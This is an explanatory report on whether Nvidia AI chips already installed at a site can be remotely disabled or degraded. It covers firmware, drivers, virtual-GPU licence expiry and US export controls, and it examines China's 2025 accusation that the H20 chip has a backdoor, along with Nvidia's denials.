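# Remote disablement and degradation of installed AI chips

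## What an installed AI chip still needs from its maker

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Some buyers outside the United States fear that Nvidia, or the US government acting through Nvidia, could switch off or weaken hardware they have already paid for. Remote disablement, as the switching off is usually called, means stopping a chip from working through a command or condition that someone controls from outside the owner's site.

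In public debate, people often confuse remotely disabling or degrading a chip with two milder things: a supplier ending updates and repairs, and a check that only reports the chip's location. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what an installed chip still needs from its maker. Much of that is files, which the owner can copy. The rest is hardware, which wears out, and permissions, which can expire.

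### From delivery to a training job

An AI server is a computer that holds several AI chips, often eight, alongside ordinary processors, storage, network cards and power supplies. Cisco's September 2026 guide to one such server, the UCS C880A M8, begins after staff have installed and cabled the machine. The administrator first configures the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer inside the server that lets staff control the machine over a network. The administrator next upgrades the firmware, then sets up the operating system, the GPU software and the network adapters, in that order.

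Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip or its board and controls start-up, power and security. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the start-up sequence for two recent generations of Nvidia GPUs, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200) and Blackwell. A small security processor inside the GPU starts as soon as the power comes on, running code that nobody can alter after manufacture. The server's software waits for it to finish, then sends it the memory address of the next piece of firmware, with a cryptographic fingerprint and signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which then checks and loads the software that manages the GPU from then on.

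All of these steps take place inside the server, and none involves contacting Nvidia. The owner still depends on Nvidia for firmware, because the signature check allows the chip to load only signed files. An owner can reload a file that Nvidia signed years ago but cannot write a substitute.

Owners can easily keep the firmware files. Those for the GPU's management processor come with the driver and sit in an ordinary folder on the server's disk, according to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*. For other components, Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.07.1* directs owners of its DGX servers to a support portal to download packages. The owner's administrator applies them, then performs the resets listed in Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* so that the new code takes effect. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* also includes instructions for forcing a downgrade to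 an earlier version.

The driver is the software on the host computer that lets the operating system and programs use the chip. Nvidia publishes the source code of one version of the driver's kernel modules, which run inside the operating system's core. Blackwell and later chips work only with that version. Outsiders can read and rebuild the published modules, but they still need Nvidia's other driver components from the same release to make them work.

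Most AI software reaches the chip through CUDA, Nvidia's programming library, which sits above the driver. On a new machine, Nvidia suggests installing the driver first, then the CUDA toolkit, then specialised libraries such as cuDNN, which supplies routines for neural networks. The owner then adds an AI framework and the data, and can start training.

Many of these packages normally arrive over the internet. When an owner installs Red Hat's version of Linux on a DGX system, for instance, the machine downloads them from both Red Hat's and Nvidia's servers. Both companies also support air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. Nvidia's instructions show how to copy the whole CUDA repository to a local disk, and its *Air-Gapped Installations* includes the option of rebuilding a machine from a disk image on removable media.

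Nvidia's *Overview and prerequisites* for Mission Control, its software for running large clusters, recommends air-gapped installation for most deployments. The customer downloads everything once, and all later software operations stay inside the data centre. This is good evidence that the ordinary software stack does not need a live connection to Nvidia, but weaker evidence about hidden functions, which no installation guide would list. The first download also needs Nvidia's cooperation, since the customer must have an access key for Nvidia's software catalogue and an account on its licensing portal. After a cutoff, an owner who has not made a local copy may be unable to download the software, and one who has will be limited to the versions available when the copy was made.

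Some of Nvidia's software also needs a licence, most visibly the software that splits one GPU among several virtual machines. A computer called a licence server issues these licences, which give time-limited permission to use particular features. The server can run in Nvidia's cloud or, according to Nvidia's documentation for its Delegated License Service, in the owner's data centre. Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clusters, says ordinary CUDA work on a whole GPU needs no licence. This is Rafay's account rather than Nvidia's, but it fits an older Nvidia guide that distinguishes deployments where software enforces the licence from those where only the contract does.

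Large training jobs run across many servers, so they also depend on network equipment, and a working chip is of little use to them if the switch connecting it has failed. Nvidia makes some of this equipment too. The NVLink switches that connect GPUs within a rack run their own firmware, and Nvidia supplies the tools that update it.

Spare parts are the only layer of support that an owner cannot secure by copying. The DGX firmware guide has separate update procedures for power supplies, internal switches, storage drives and network cards, and any of these parts can also break.

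| Layer | Who controls it | Outside connection needed to run? | Can the owner keep a working copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia fixes the design; the owner holds the device | No | Only by buying spares |
| Firmware | Nvidia writes and signs it; the owner installs it | No, only to fetch updates | Yes, of versions already downloaded |
| Driver | Nvidia, with part of the source code public | No | Yes |
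| CUDA and related libraries | Nvidia | No | Yes, in a local mirror |
| Licensed software | Nvidia, through licence terms | Some products need a licence server, which can be on site | Yes, but the permission may lapse |
| Network equipment | Nvidia or another vendor | No | Firmware yes, hardware only as spares |
| Spare parts | Nvidia, server makers and component suppliers | No, but supply must continue | Only by stockpiling |

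### Three ways to lose the use of a chip

Remote disablement means that someone outside the site stops a chip from working. A kill switch is a built-in function that would make this possible, whether or not the maker discloses it. A backdoor is a hidden way to reach or control a system without its owner's knowledge or consent. The two terms often appear together, as they did when Chinese authorities made accusations about Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company denied. They differ because a backdoor might only leak data, while the maker might openly document a kill switch.

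When a maker withdraws support, it ends updates, licences, repairs or spare parts but does not change the chip itself, so a training job that ran the day before the cutoff can still run the day after. The result is degradation, a loss of speed, features, security or reliability that stops short of a full halt. Security holes stay open, new AI software may eventually require a CUDA version the owner cannot get, and each broken part reduces capacity. How fast this happens depends on failure rates and on how well the owner stocked up.

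A chip or its software can also be made to run only while a permit is valid. The supplier can then stop it by not renewing the permit, without sending a command. An air gap protects against hostile commands, but it can also block renewal and let the permit expire. Nvidia's virtual-GPU software already works like this on a small scale. According to Nvidia's documentation, a virtual machine that never obtains a licence drops to idle-level computing performance after 20 minutes. Some researchers have proposed offline licensing, which would extend the idea to the whole chip.

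Location verification checks whether a chip is at the location stated by its owner or in its export licence. It belongs in none of these groups because by itself it only produces a report. It can be used to shut down a chip only if someone makes the chip's permission to run depend on the result.

### Owned chips and rented ones

Everything so far assumes that the owner keeps the chips in a building it controls. Many users instead rent time on AI chips, which may be in another country, from a large cloud company or a neocloud, a newer firm whose main business is renting out AI chips. The operator can cut off such a customer by closing its account, without any special function in the chip. The customer is then left with only the data and programs it saved elsewhere.

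Renting has been important to Chinese companies. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a firm that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the country's export licensing, issued a rule intended to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

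According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's arithmetic speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 570 chips rated at 21,000 units each, the ceiling BIS uses for the H200 class, would reach it. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

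A Chinese company renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia could therefore lose it within months without anyone altering a chip. The data centre would keep its hardware and could rent it to somebody else. Reports that a foreign customer was "cut off" from AI chips often describe this kind of event, so they are poor evidence of what a supplier can do to a machine in the customer's own building.

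### Export controls and the buyers who worry

Export controls are rules that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods to certain countries or customers. The US controls on AI chips, aimed mainly at China, began with a rule of 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). They apply mainly at the point of sale. In January 2026, BIS began allowing case-by-case licences to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume of that product sold for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips' performance before export, and the buyer must screen its remote users. The conditions do not require the chips to have a way to be turned off.

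Chinese buyers still have reason to worry, because US policy keeps changing. The US government halted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits, in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). By November 2026 Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, even though it had US approval and had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The customers who bought those chips now own hardware from a product line that Nvidia has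 stopped selling to their country.

Buyers with permission have a less obvious version of the same problem. Several Gulf, European and Asian states are building national computing capacity on American chips, and the terms on which they can expand it have changed repeatedly. A US rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally removed most of it only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the November measure also restored earlier licence requirements for country groups that include the Gulf states, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. These changes do not switch off chips already running in Abu Dhabi or Singapore, but data centres there must import more chips to expand, as well as any replacement GPUs.

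Export law can also apply to chips after they are installed. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that sales of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence even when the buyer is outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) added that, "until further notice", it did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of such chips. This temporary exemption suggests that BIS believes it can regulate use and servicing. An order to stop would be enforced through legal penalties, so a chip would keep running if its operator ignored the order.

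### A test for remote shutdown

An outsider can shut down a chip in its owner's building only if four conditions are met. The chip needs a function that can stop or cripple it, and a channel through which a command, or the absence of a renewal, can trigger that function. Someone must have the authority to use it, which in practice means having both a legal basis and the right cryptographic key or account. The owner must also be unable to undo the effect.

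A documented feature of Nvidia's chips shows why the parts need separate evidence. The Linux kernel documentation describes settings that software can change without new firmware, including the configuration of the NVLink connections between GPUs. The chip can store a setting so that it applies at later start-ups. A bad value might well hurt performance, so something like a degradation function exists. But the documented channel runs from the server's own driver, so an outsider would first have to get into the server.

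The virtual-GPU licence comes closer, because it has a function that cuts performance, a licence server that acts as the channel, and a company entitled to refuse renewal. But it still falls short if Rafay is right about ordinary CUDA work, because the owner could avoid needing the licence by using the chip whole instead of dividing it.

An owner who has kept copies of the firmware, driver and CUDA can wipe a server and rebuild it after a faulty or hostile update, provided the chip still accepts the older files. If the owner has always downloaded these files from Nvidia's servers and kept no copies, it would have to ask Nvidia for them.

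## China's accusations over the H20 chip and Nvidia's denials

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator made the best-known accusation that a supplier can switch off AI chips from abroad. It concerned the H20, which the US government had just allowed Nvidia to sell in China again after blocking sales in April 2025. Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from TSMC, its Taiwanese manufacturer, according to a Reuters report in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

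The reception in China was cool. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) traces much of the scepticism to public remarks by two members of the US cabinet, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick. They had said that the H20 was a "fourth-generation" chip, not an advanced one, and that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the reversal.

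On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on social media that foreign manufacturers might deliberately build backdoors into chips, devices or software. Its examples all involved spying, such as a manufacturer sending a signal that turns on a microphone or collects data in the background. A few days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

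### The notice of 31 July 2025

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia. According to Geopolitechs' full translation of the short public notice, the CAC said Nvidia's computing chips had recently "been exposed for having serious security issues". It added that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies for computing chips were "already mature". Under three laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, the agency required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s sold to China and to submit supporting materials.

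The H20 comes up only in that final demand. The sentence about mature technology is about Nvidia's computing chips in general, and a technology can be mature without being in a particular product. Read literally, the CAC's notice repeated other people's claims that the capability existed and did not report finding a shutdown function in an H20. But by demanding that Nvidia explain the risks from backdoors "in" the chip, the CAC implied, without stating it, that there were risks to explain.

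English-language accounts lost much of this. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, is milder on one point, describing the chips as "alleged to pose" security risks. Heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* changed "mature" to "sophisticated". In *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduced a stronger press version, in which Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". That wording turns a claim about the state of a technology into a claim about a feature already installed. Translation doesn't fully explain the discrepancy, because the Chinese business publication Caixin, in its *CX Briefing* (2025), also took the CAC to be asserting that tracking and shutdown technologies were built into the H20.

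The CAC did not name its American experts. The closest published match is Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), which appeared nearly three months earlier. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who had designed chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed with him. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after sale. Both statements could be true, because a chip may contain the parts needed for tracking even if nobody has set up the servers and software to use them.

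Foster made no such claim about shutdown. He also wanted to prevent chips from starting unless they were properly licensed, but Reuters described this as more technologically complex than location checks, and Foster was still asking chip companies, "How would you actually implement this?" If this article was the CAC's source, the agency extended a claim about tracking to remote shutdown. It may have had a different source, but it has not identified one.

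The CAC mentioned a function that stops the chip, the first condition for a remote shutdown, but not the other three conditions. Anyone trying to check the accusation could not tell from the notice whether to look in the silicon, the firmware or the driver.

The summons was also a fairly light legal step. Geopolitechs notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and that the maximum fine for a company that leaves known security defects unfixed is only 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* reports that experts told the Chinese outlet TMTPost the summons was early-stage supervision, not a formal investigation. Nvidia was already under formal investigation in an antitrust case that another Chinese regulator had opened in December 2024.

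The CAC could have taken the more serious step of opening a formal cybersecurity review. It opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in March 2023 and ruled seven weeks later that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese firms became wary of buying them. The CAC appears never to have opened such a review into Nvidia.

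### State-linked media and the missing test

The day after the summons, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" appeared under the name of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. According to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*, its author wanted Nvidia to produce "convincing security proofs". Many readers abroad took the commentary as a formal statement from the party leadership.

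David Bandurski of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, showed that the piece was less authoritative than it seemed, because the newspaper never printed it. Meng Fanzhe, a young commentary editor, posted it to the paper's commentary account on the messaging app WeChat, with a chatty video, and signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". Bandurski regards it as an officially tolerated attack meant to spread online. He suggests that perhaps every outlet covering the story missed the distinction, though Reuters did mention the social media account.

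In August, Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that Nvidia chips could achieve functions including "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. This went well beyond the CAC's notice because it described a mechanism, or at least a place to look for one.

The evidence for the accusation was weak. According to Techedt's (2025) summary, the article argued that hardware and software exploits might allow remote control of the H20, and cited a US surveillance initiative from 1992 and a bill from May 2025. These are evidence that some Americans wanted access to, or control over, other people's devices, but not that the H20 provided it. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought existing chips lacked the feature it would require, at least in the form they wanted.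 The article also complained that the chip was neither environmentally friendly nor advanced, and reminded consumers that they could choose not to buy it. Those arguments are about purchasing and would apply equally to a chip with no backdoor.

No Chinese regulator, laboratory or state outlet appears to have published a test, an identified sample or a technical finding about an H20 backdoor by early December 2026. The CAC also does not appear to have released the material it demanded from Nvidia or announced whether it was satisfied. A useful finding would identify the chip and its firmware version, describe the command and how it reached the chip, and let another laboratory repeat the result. Chinese engineers had H20s to examine, since Nvidia had sold the chip in China before the April block.

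Sixteen months have passed without any published result, so the accusation rests on what Americans said about their own plans. Officials who had found something would have had good reasons to show it, since it could have dissuaded Chinese companies that were still eager to buy the chip and embarrassed the US government. But the lack of a published result doesn't prove that the chip has no hidden functions. Inspection could miss some of them, and an intelligence agency that found a backdoor might keep it secret to study it.

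### Nvidia's replies

On the day of the summons, an Nvidia spokesperson told the Chinese newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* by email that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. Nvidia repeated this to Reuters the next day.

Nvidia gave a fuller answer in August in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote the post, and the company released it in English and Chinese. Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

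With "do not", Reber was answering the CAC. With "should not", he was answering American "pundits and policymakers" who, he noted, were proposing to make kill switches compulsory. He devoted most of the post to this argument with Washington, so it contains a good deal about why a kill switch would be unwise and very little about how anyone could confirm that the H20 lacks one.

Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted communications, but a system called key escrow let the government obtain the keys and read the messages. Researchers found flaws that would have let malicious parties tamper with the system, and users distrusted it because they knew the government had access. Reber argues that a kill switch would likewise be a single point of failure, which an attacker could capture and use against every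 owner at once.

The Clipper comparison is a good argument against requiring kill switches, but it gives less support to Nvidia's denial. Clipper was a public programme, and outside researchers found its flaws because they knew there was something to examine. A secret switch in a commercial GPU would not get that scrutiny until someone suspected it existed. Clipper also gave the government access to messages, whereas the CAC was asking about a way to stop a machine, which an owner would notice the first time anyone used it.

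Reber also distinguishes optional software from controls built into hardware. He does not regard the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone as a model for a GPU kill switch, because phone owners choose whether to turn it on and they control it. He puts Nvidia's diagnostics, performance monitoring and security patches in the same category, since customers use them knowingly and with consent. He compares a hardwired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

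The distinction matters to an owner who fears a cutoff, because software that the owner can decline or remove is much easier to defend against than a circuit in the chip. But several things that Reber considers acceptable can still leave an owner dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia can decline to renew the virtual-GPU licence, for example, even though the licence is openly documented. Nvidia's later monitoring service for data-centre operators, which can report where chips are, is also optional, but The Decoder reports that location checking has aroused suspicion in Beijing.

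Nvidia's denial is worth taking seriously because the company had a lot to lose if it proved false. The denial was public and broad enough that a confirmed backdoor would be embarrassing. China accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's sales in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and customers elsewhere would be unlikely to ignore a backdoor in one of the company's chips.

Nvidia's denial cannot show what is in the chip. A company that had installed a switch under a secret government order would have published much the same statement. A truthful denial covers only what Nvidia knows, so it does not rule out an undiscovered flaw or a change that someone else made to a server on its way to the customer. Reber lists "independent validation" as part of good security practice, but he names no outside laboratory that had examined the H20. Even if everything in the denial is true, Nvidia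 could still stop supplying updates and spare parts, which requires no backdoor.

### From the H20 to the H200

Before the technical question was resolved, Chinese officials sent notices over several weeks to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government or national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. As Bloomberg's sources described it, the guidance was not a ban.

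It is hard to tell how much difference the guidance made, because delays on the US side would have made new H20s hard to get even if the Chinese government had welcomed them. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H20 to China if it paid the US government 15% of the revenue. By December, according to The Information, Nvidia was still telling investors that the US government had not published a regulation to put this into effect and that the company had sold no H20s under the arrangement.

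Attention then moved to the H200, a much more powerful chip. When the US government opened the way for sales in early 2026, Chinese authorities restricted purchases, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). They began easing the restrictions in July, when they told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek to expect permission to buy limited numbers. Companies would have to explain why they could not use a Chinese chip instead. Analysts told Feng and colleagues that the aim was to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training advanced models while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

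In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Chinese officials wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers grow, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

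About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, which has its own customs system, by early November, according to two unnamed people in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The stockpile could have been smaller than they believed, because Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China came to only $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The same article implies that an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan a year earlier. Even at half that price per chip, 600,000 chips would cost 75 billion yuan, or more than $10 billion. Purchases through intermediaries and the way Nvidia assigns sales to countries may explain some of the gap.

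Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt in Hopper shipments on 17 November without explaining the reason or saying whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A backlog of chips that Chinese customs would not admit could explain the halt, but this is a guess.

### Security, bargaining or industrial policy

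Observers have offered three explanations for China's conduct: officials sincerely feared the chips, they wanted leverage in trade talks, or they wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Knowing the motive would not establish whether the H20 has a shutdown function, since officials could be sincerely mistaken or could make a true accusation for tactical reasons. But no test has been published, so outsiders have little to go on except the CAC's word, and how far to trust it depends partly on why the agency made the accusation.

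There is a reasonable case that China's concern was sincere. Members of Congress were openly proposing chips that would not start without a licence, and in May eight of them had introduced the Chip Security Act, a narrower bill on location checks. Five days after the summons, a senior US official confirmed that Washington was discussing "software or physical changes" to improve location tracking, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). A regulator expecting hundreds of thousands of new American chips could reasonably ask for evidence before companies installed them. The H20 guidance also looks like a security policy, because officials pressed hardest where a failure or leak would do the most damage. The later record fits poorly with sincere concern, because Chinese officials let in some H200s a year afterwards without announcing that anyone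 had cleared them of backdoors, although the H200 belongs to the same Hopper family as the H20.

The argument that China was bargaining rests mostly on timing. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after US and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm and two weeks after the US reversal on the H20. A summons takes little effort, attracts attention and is easy to drop. This kind of pressure can work, since the Micron review led to direct talks between the Chinese government and senior American politicians, including the commerce secretary. Denying that China had asked for the H20 also made it harder for Washington to present the sales as a concession that China should reciprocate.

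Bargaining for better chips explains China's actions in 2026 less well, because China gained access to such chips in January and its government then kept most of them out. Chinese negotiators may have been holding out for something more valuable, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or the equipment for making advanced chips, but news reports give domestic reasons for the H200 restrictions.

Those reasons are the core of the industrial-policy explanation. In July 2025 the research firm Rhodium Group argued in *Back to the Future* that the US aim of keeping China dependent on American AI technology did not fit with Beijing's push for self-reliance. Headlines that the Hoover Institution collected from one day that August reported that Chinese cities were aiming for 70% self-sufficiency in AI chips and that China had turned against the H20 after "insulting" remarks by Lutnick. The rules for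 the H200 also favored domestic chips. Buyers had to justify passing over a Chinese product, and officials wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference (running a finished model), where domestic chips are more competitive.

| What Chinese officials or state-linked media did | Sincere security concern | Trade bargaining | Support for domestic chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summoned Nvidia, July 2025 | Good fit, given US plans for tracking | Good fit on timing | Possible |
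| Published hostile commentaries, August 2025 | Weak, without technical evidence | Good fit as cheap pressure | Good fit, since they steered buyers away |
| Discouraged H20 purchases, August 2025 | Good fit, strictest for government work | Possible | Good fit, since the notices went to many firms |
| Restricted H200 purchases, early 2026 | Possible, but no published finding | Weak, since the US had already allowed sales | Good fit |
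| Let in small numbers for training, July to November 2026 | Mixed: commercial training is less sensitive, but no announced clearance | Possible | Good fit, since buyers had to justify each purchase |
| Wanted most H200s kept outside the mainland, August 2026 | Mixed | Possible | Good fit, and the reported reason |

Support for domestic chips fits more of these acts than any other motive, and it fits the ones from 2026 best. It does not explain why the dispute began with an accusation about backdoors, when officials could have told companies to buy from Huawei. The American proposals of spring and summer 2025 are the most likely cause of that accusation, whether they alarmed the CAC or only gave it a convenient argument. An official who wants Huawei to succeed may also sincerely believe that American chips are a risk, and that belief is useful in persuading reluctant companies to switch.

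Those companies have remained reluctant. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Nvidia had come back too late because Chinese-made chips had taken over the market. By the end of October, though, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow. Firms would probably not pay such prices if they thought a sudden shutdown was likely, although they may have decided that a risky chip was better than none.

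Housing H200s outside the mainland keeps American hardware away from mainland networks, which suits a government afraid of spying or sabotage. But it increases the risk that a Chinese company will be cut off from its chips, because chips in a foreign data centre are subject to another country's law, and a large site may also fall under the November 2026 US rule on remote access.

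## What Nvidia's documentation says about drivers, firmware and licences

No test of the H20 has been published, so the best public evidence of how Nvidia's chips depend on the company is its manuals, licence agreements and support schedules. These are fairly reliable about ordinary dependencies, because customers build data centres from them and would soon notice mistakes. They show that the effect of a cutoff varies greatly with the software a cluster runs. They give no date by which plain servers with archived software would stop working, but a cluster that uses Nvidia's virtual-GPU software and gets its licences from Nvidia's cloud could lose almost all its computing power in about a week.

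### From power-on to a running program

The Linux kernel documentation lists what the driver sends to the security processor of a Hopper or Blackwell GPU at start-up. The message contains the address, fingerprint and signature of the next piece of firmware, a public key, the position of a reserved area of GPU memory and the address of a set of start-up arguments. The list includes no licence, expiry date or network address. The start-up arguments could in principle carry such information, but they sit in the server's own memory, and the Linux side of the exchange is open source.

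The next stage starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), a second small processor on the chip. It takes over set-up and management work that the driver used to do on the server's main processor. Nvidia supplies GSP firmware files for each chip generation, and an administrator can check the running version with a standard command, according to Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. The driver's kernel modules then make the GPU available to the operating system. When someone starts a training program, the CUDA libraries pass its instructions through the driver to the chip. Developers usually compile those instructions beforehand with the CUDA toolkit, which works offline.

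As far as the documentation shows, none of these steps contacts Nvidia, and the fact that the chips run at air-gapped sites supports this. However, an expiry date hidden in the firmware would go unnoticed at those sites, because it would have no effect until the date arrived.

Some Nvidia software makes outside connections. Nvidia's driver licence states that the company will collect configuration data from Windows users during installation, but describes no such collection on Linux, which most AI clusters run. Nvidia's virtual-GPU documentation, updated in November 2026, lists as a known issue that the Windows graphics driver sends a remote call to an Nvidia download address. The chip doesn't need either connection to run. An owner who wants to know what a machine contacts should record its network traffic as well as read the manual.

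### What the open-source driver changes

The Linux kernel changes constantly, and a driver built for one version often fails on a later one. Because Nvidia's open kernel modules come with source code, an owner cut off from Nvidia can still repair them. The driver licence allows customers to modify any part that Nvidia supplies as source.

But the modules are only the middle layer of the driver. The CUDA libraries above them are closed and are the same files whichever type of kernel module the owner chooses. The GSP firmware below them is also closed, and it does part of the driver's work. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reproduces a note in which Nvidia described its driver as split between the host processor and the GSP. Another known issue in the virtual-GPU documentation is that an owner who uses the open modules cannot turn the GSP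 firmware off.

Nvidia's announcement of the open modules warned that all the layers must come from the same release. So although a cut-off owner can keep an old driver working on a new Linux kernel, they cannot use the source code to make it accept newer Nvidia libraries.

Nouveau, a driver that volunteers and Linux companies develop, offers more independence but much less capability. Nvidia has put the GSP firmware that Nouveau needs into the public collection from which Linux distributions take their firmware, so signed copies now exist on many servers that Nvidia does not control. However, Nouveau cannot run CUDA, so it is not yet a substitute for a training cluster. A reply in *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, says that Nvidia's closed libraries cannot currently run on Nouveau and recommends using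 them with the open modules in production.

Customers of AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, depend less on their supplier for software above the firmware than Nvidia's customers do. AMD's kernel driver is part of the standard Linux kernel, and most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is open source. Outsiders could keep adapting both to new AI software after a cutoff, although they would still need AMD's closed, signed firmware.

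### Virtual GPUs and their licences

Nvidia's virtual-GPU software can divide a chip among virtual machines or give a whole chip to one, and it needs a licence even in the second case, according to Nvidia's *Licensing*. To avoid the licence, the owner has to stop using the virtual-GPU layer, either by running programs directly on the server (bare metal) or by handing the physical chip to one virtual machine (pass-through).

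Rafay's account that ordinary CUDA work on a whole GPU needs no licence is accurate if limited to those two arrangements. According to Nvidia's documentation, software enforces the AI Enterprise licence only on virtual GPUs for computing. *NVIDIA Enterprise Licensing Guide*, a secondary summary of the company's rules, likewise says that customers need a licence server only for the virtual-GPU drivers. Graphics work has stricter rules. According to Nvidia's guide to its graphics products, software enforces the licence for professional 3D graphics even on bare metal, while the licence for ordinary PC applications on bare metal is enforced only by contract. Operators of AI training clusters have little reason to use either product.

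When a virtual machine starts, it reads a configuration file containing the licence server's address, then requests a licence, which it returns at shutdown. The configuration file is valid for 12 years in current versions, so its expiry is unlikely to cause trouble after a cutoff. But in Nvidia's sample output, the licence expires the day after the check, so the virtual machine has to keep renewing it.

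What happens when renewal fails depends on the product and on whether the machine ever had a licence.

| Situation | Time at full performance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Computing: machine gets no licence at start-up | 20 minutes | Computing performance drops to an idle level |
| Computing: licensed machine loses contact with its server | 7 days by default with a cloud server; adjustable with an on-site one | Performance degrades until the machine gets a licence again |
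| Graphics, version 16: machine gets no licence at start-up | 20 minutes | Display capped at 15 frames per second and CUDA slowed; after 24 hours, 3 frames per second and CUDA stops |

The figures for version 16 come from Nvidia's older manual. The current graphics guide still lists both deadlines, 20 minutes and 24 hours, but not the frame rates. Nvidia does not quantify "idle level", but a training job would be useless at anything close to it. A valid licence restores full performance immediately.

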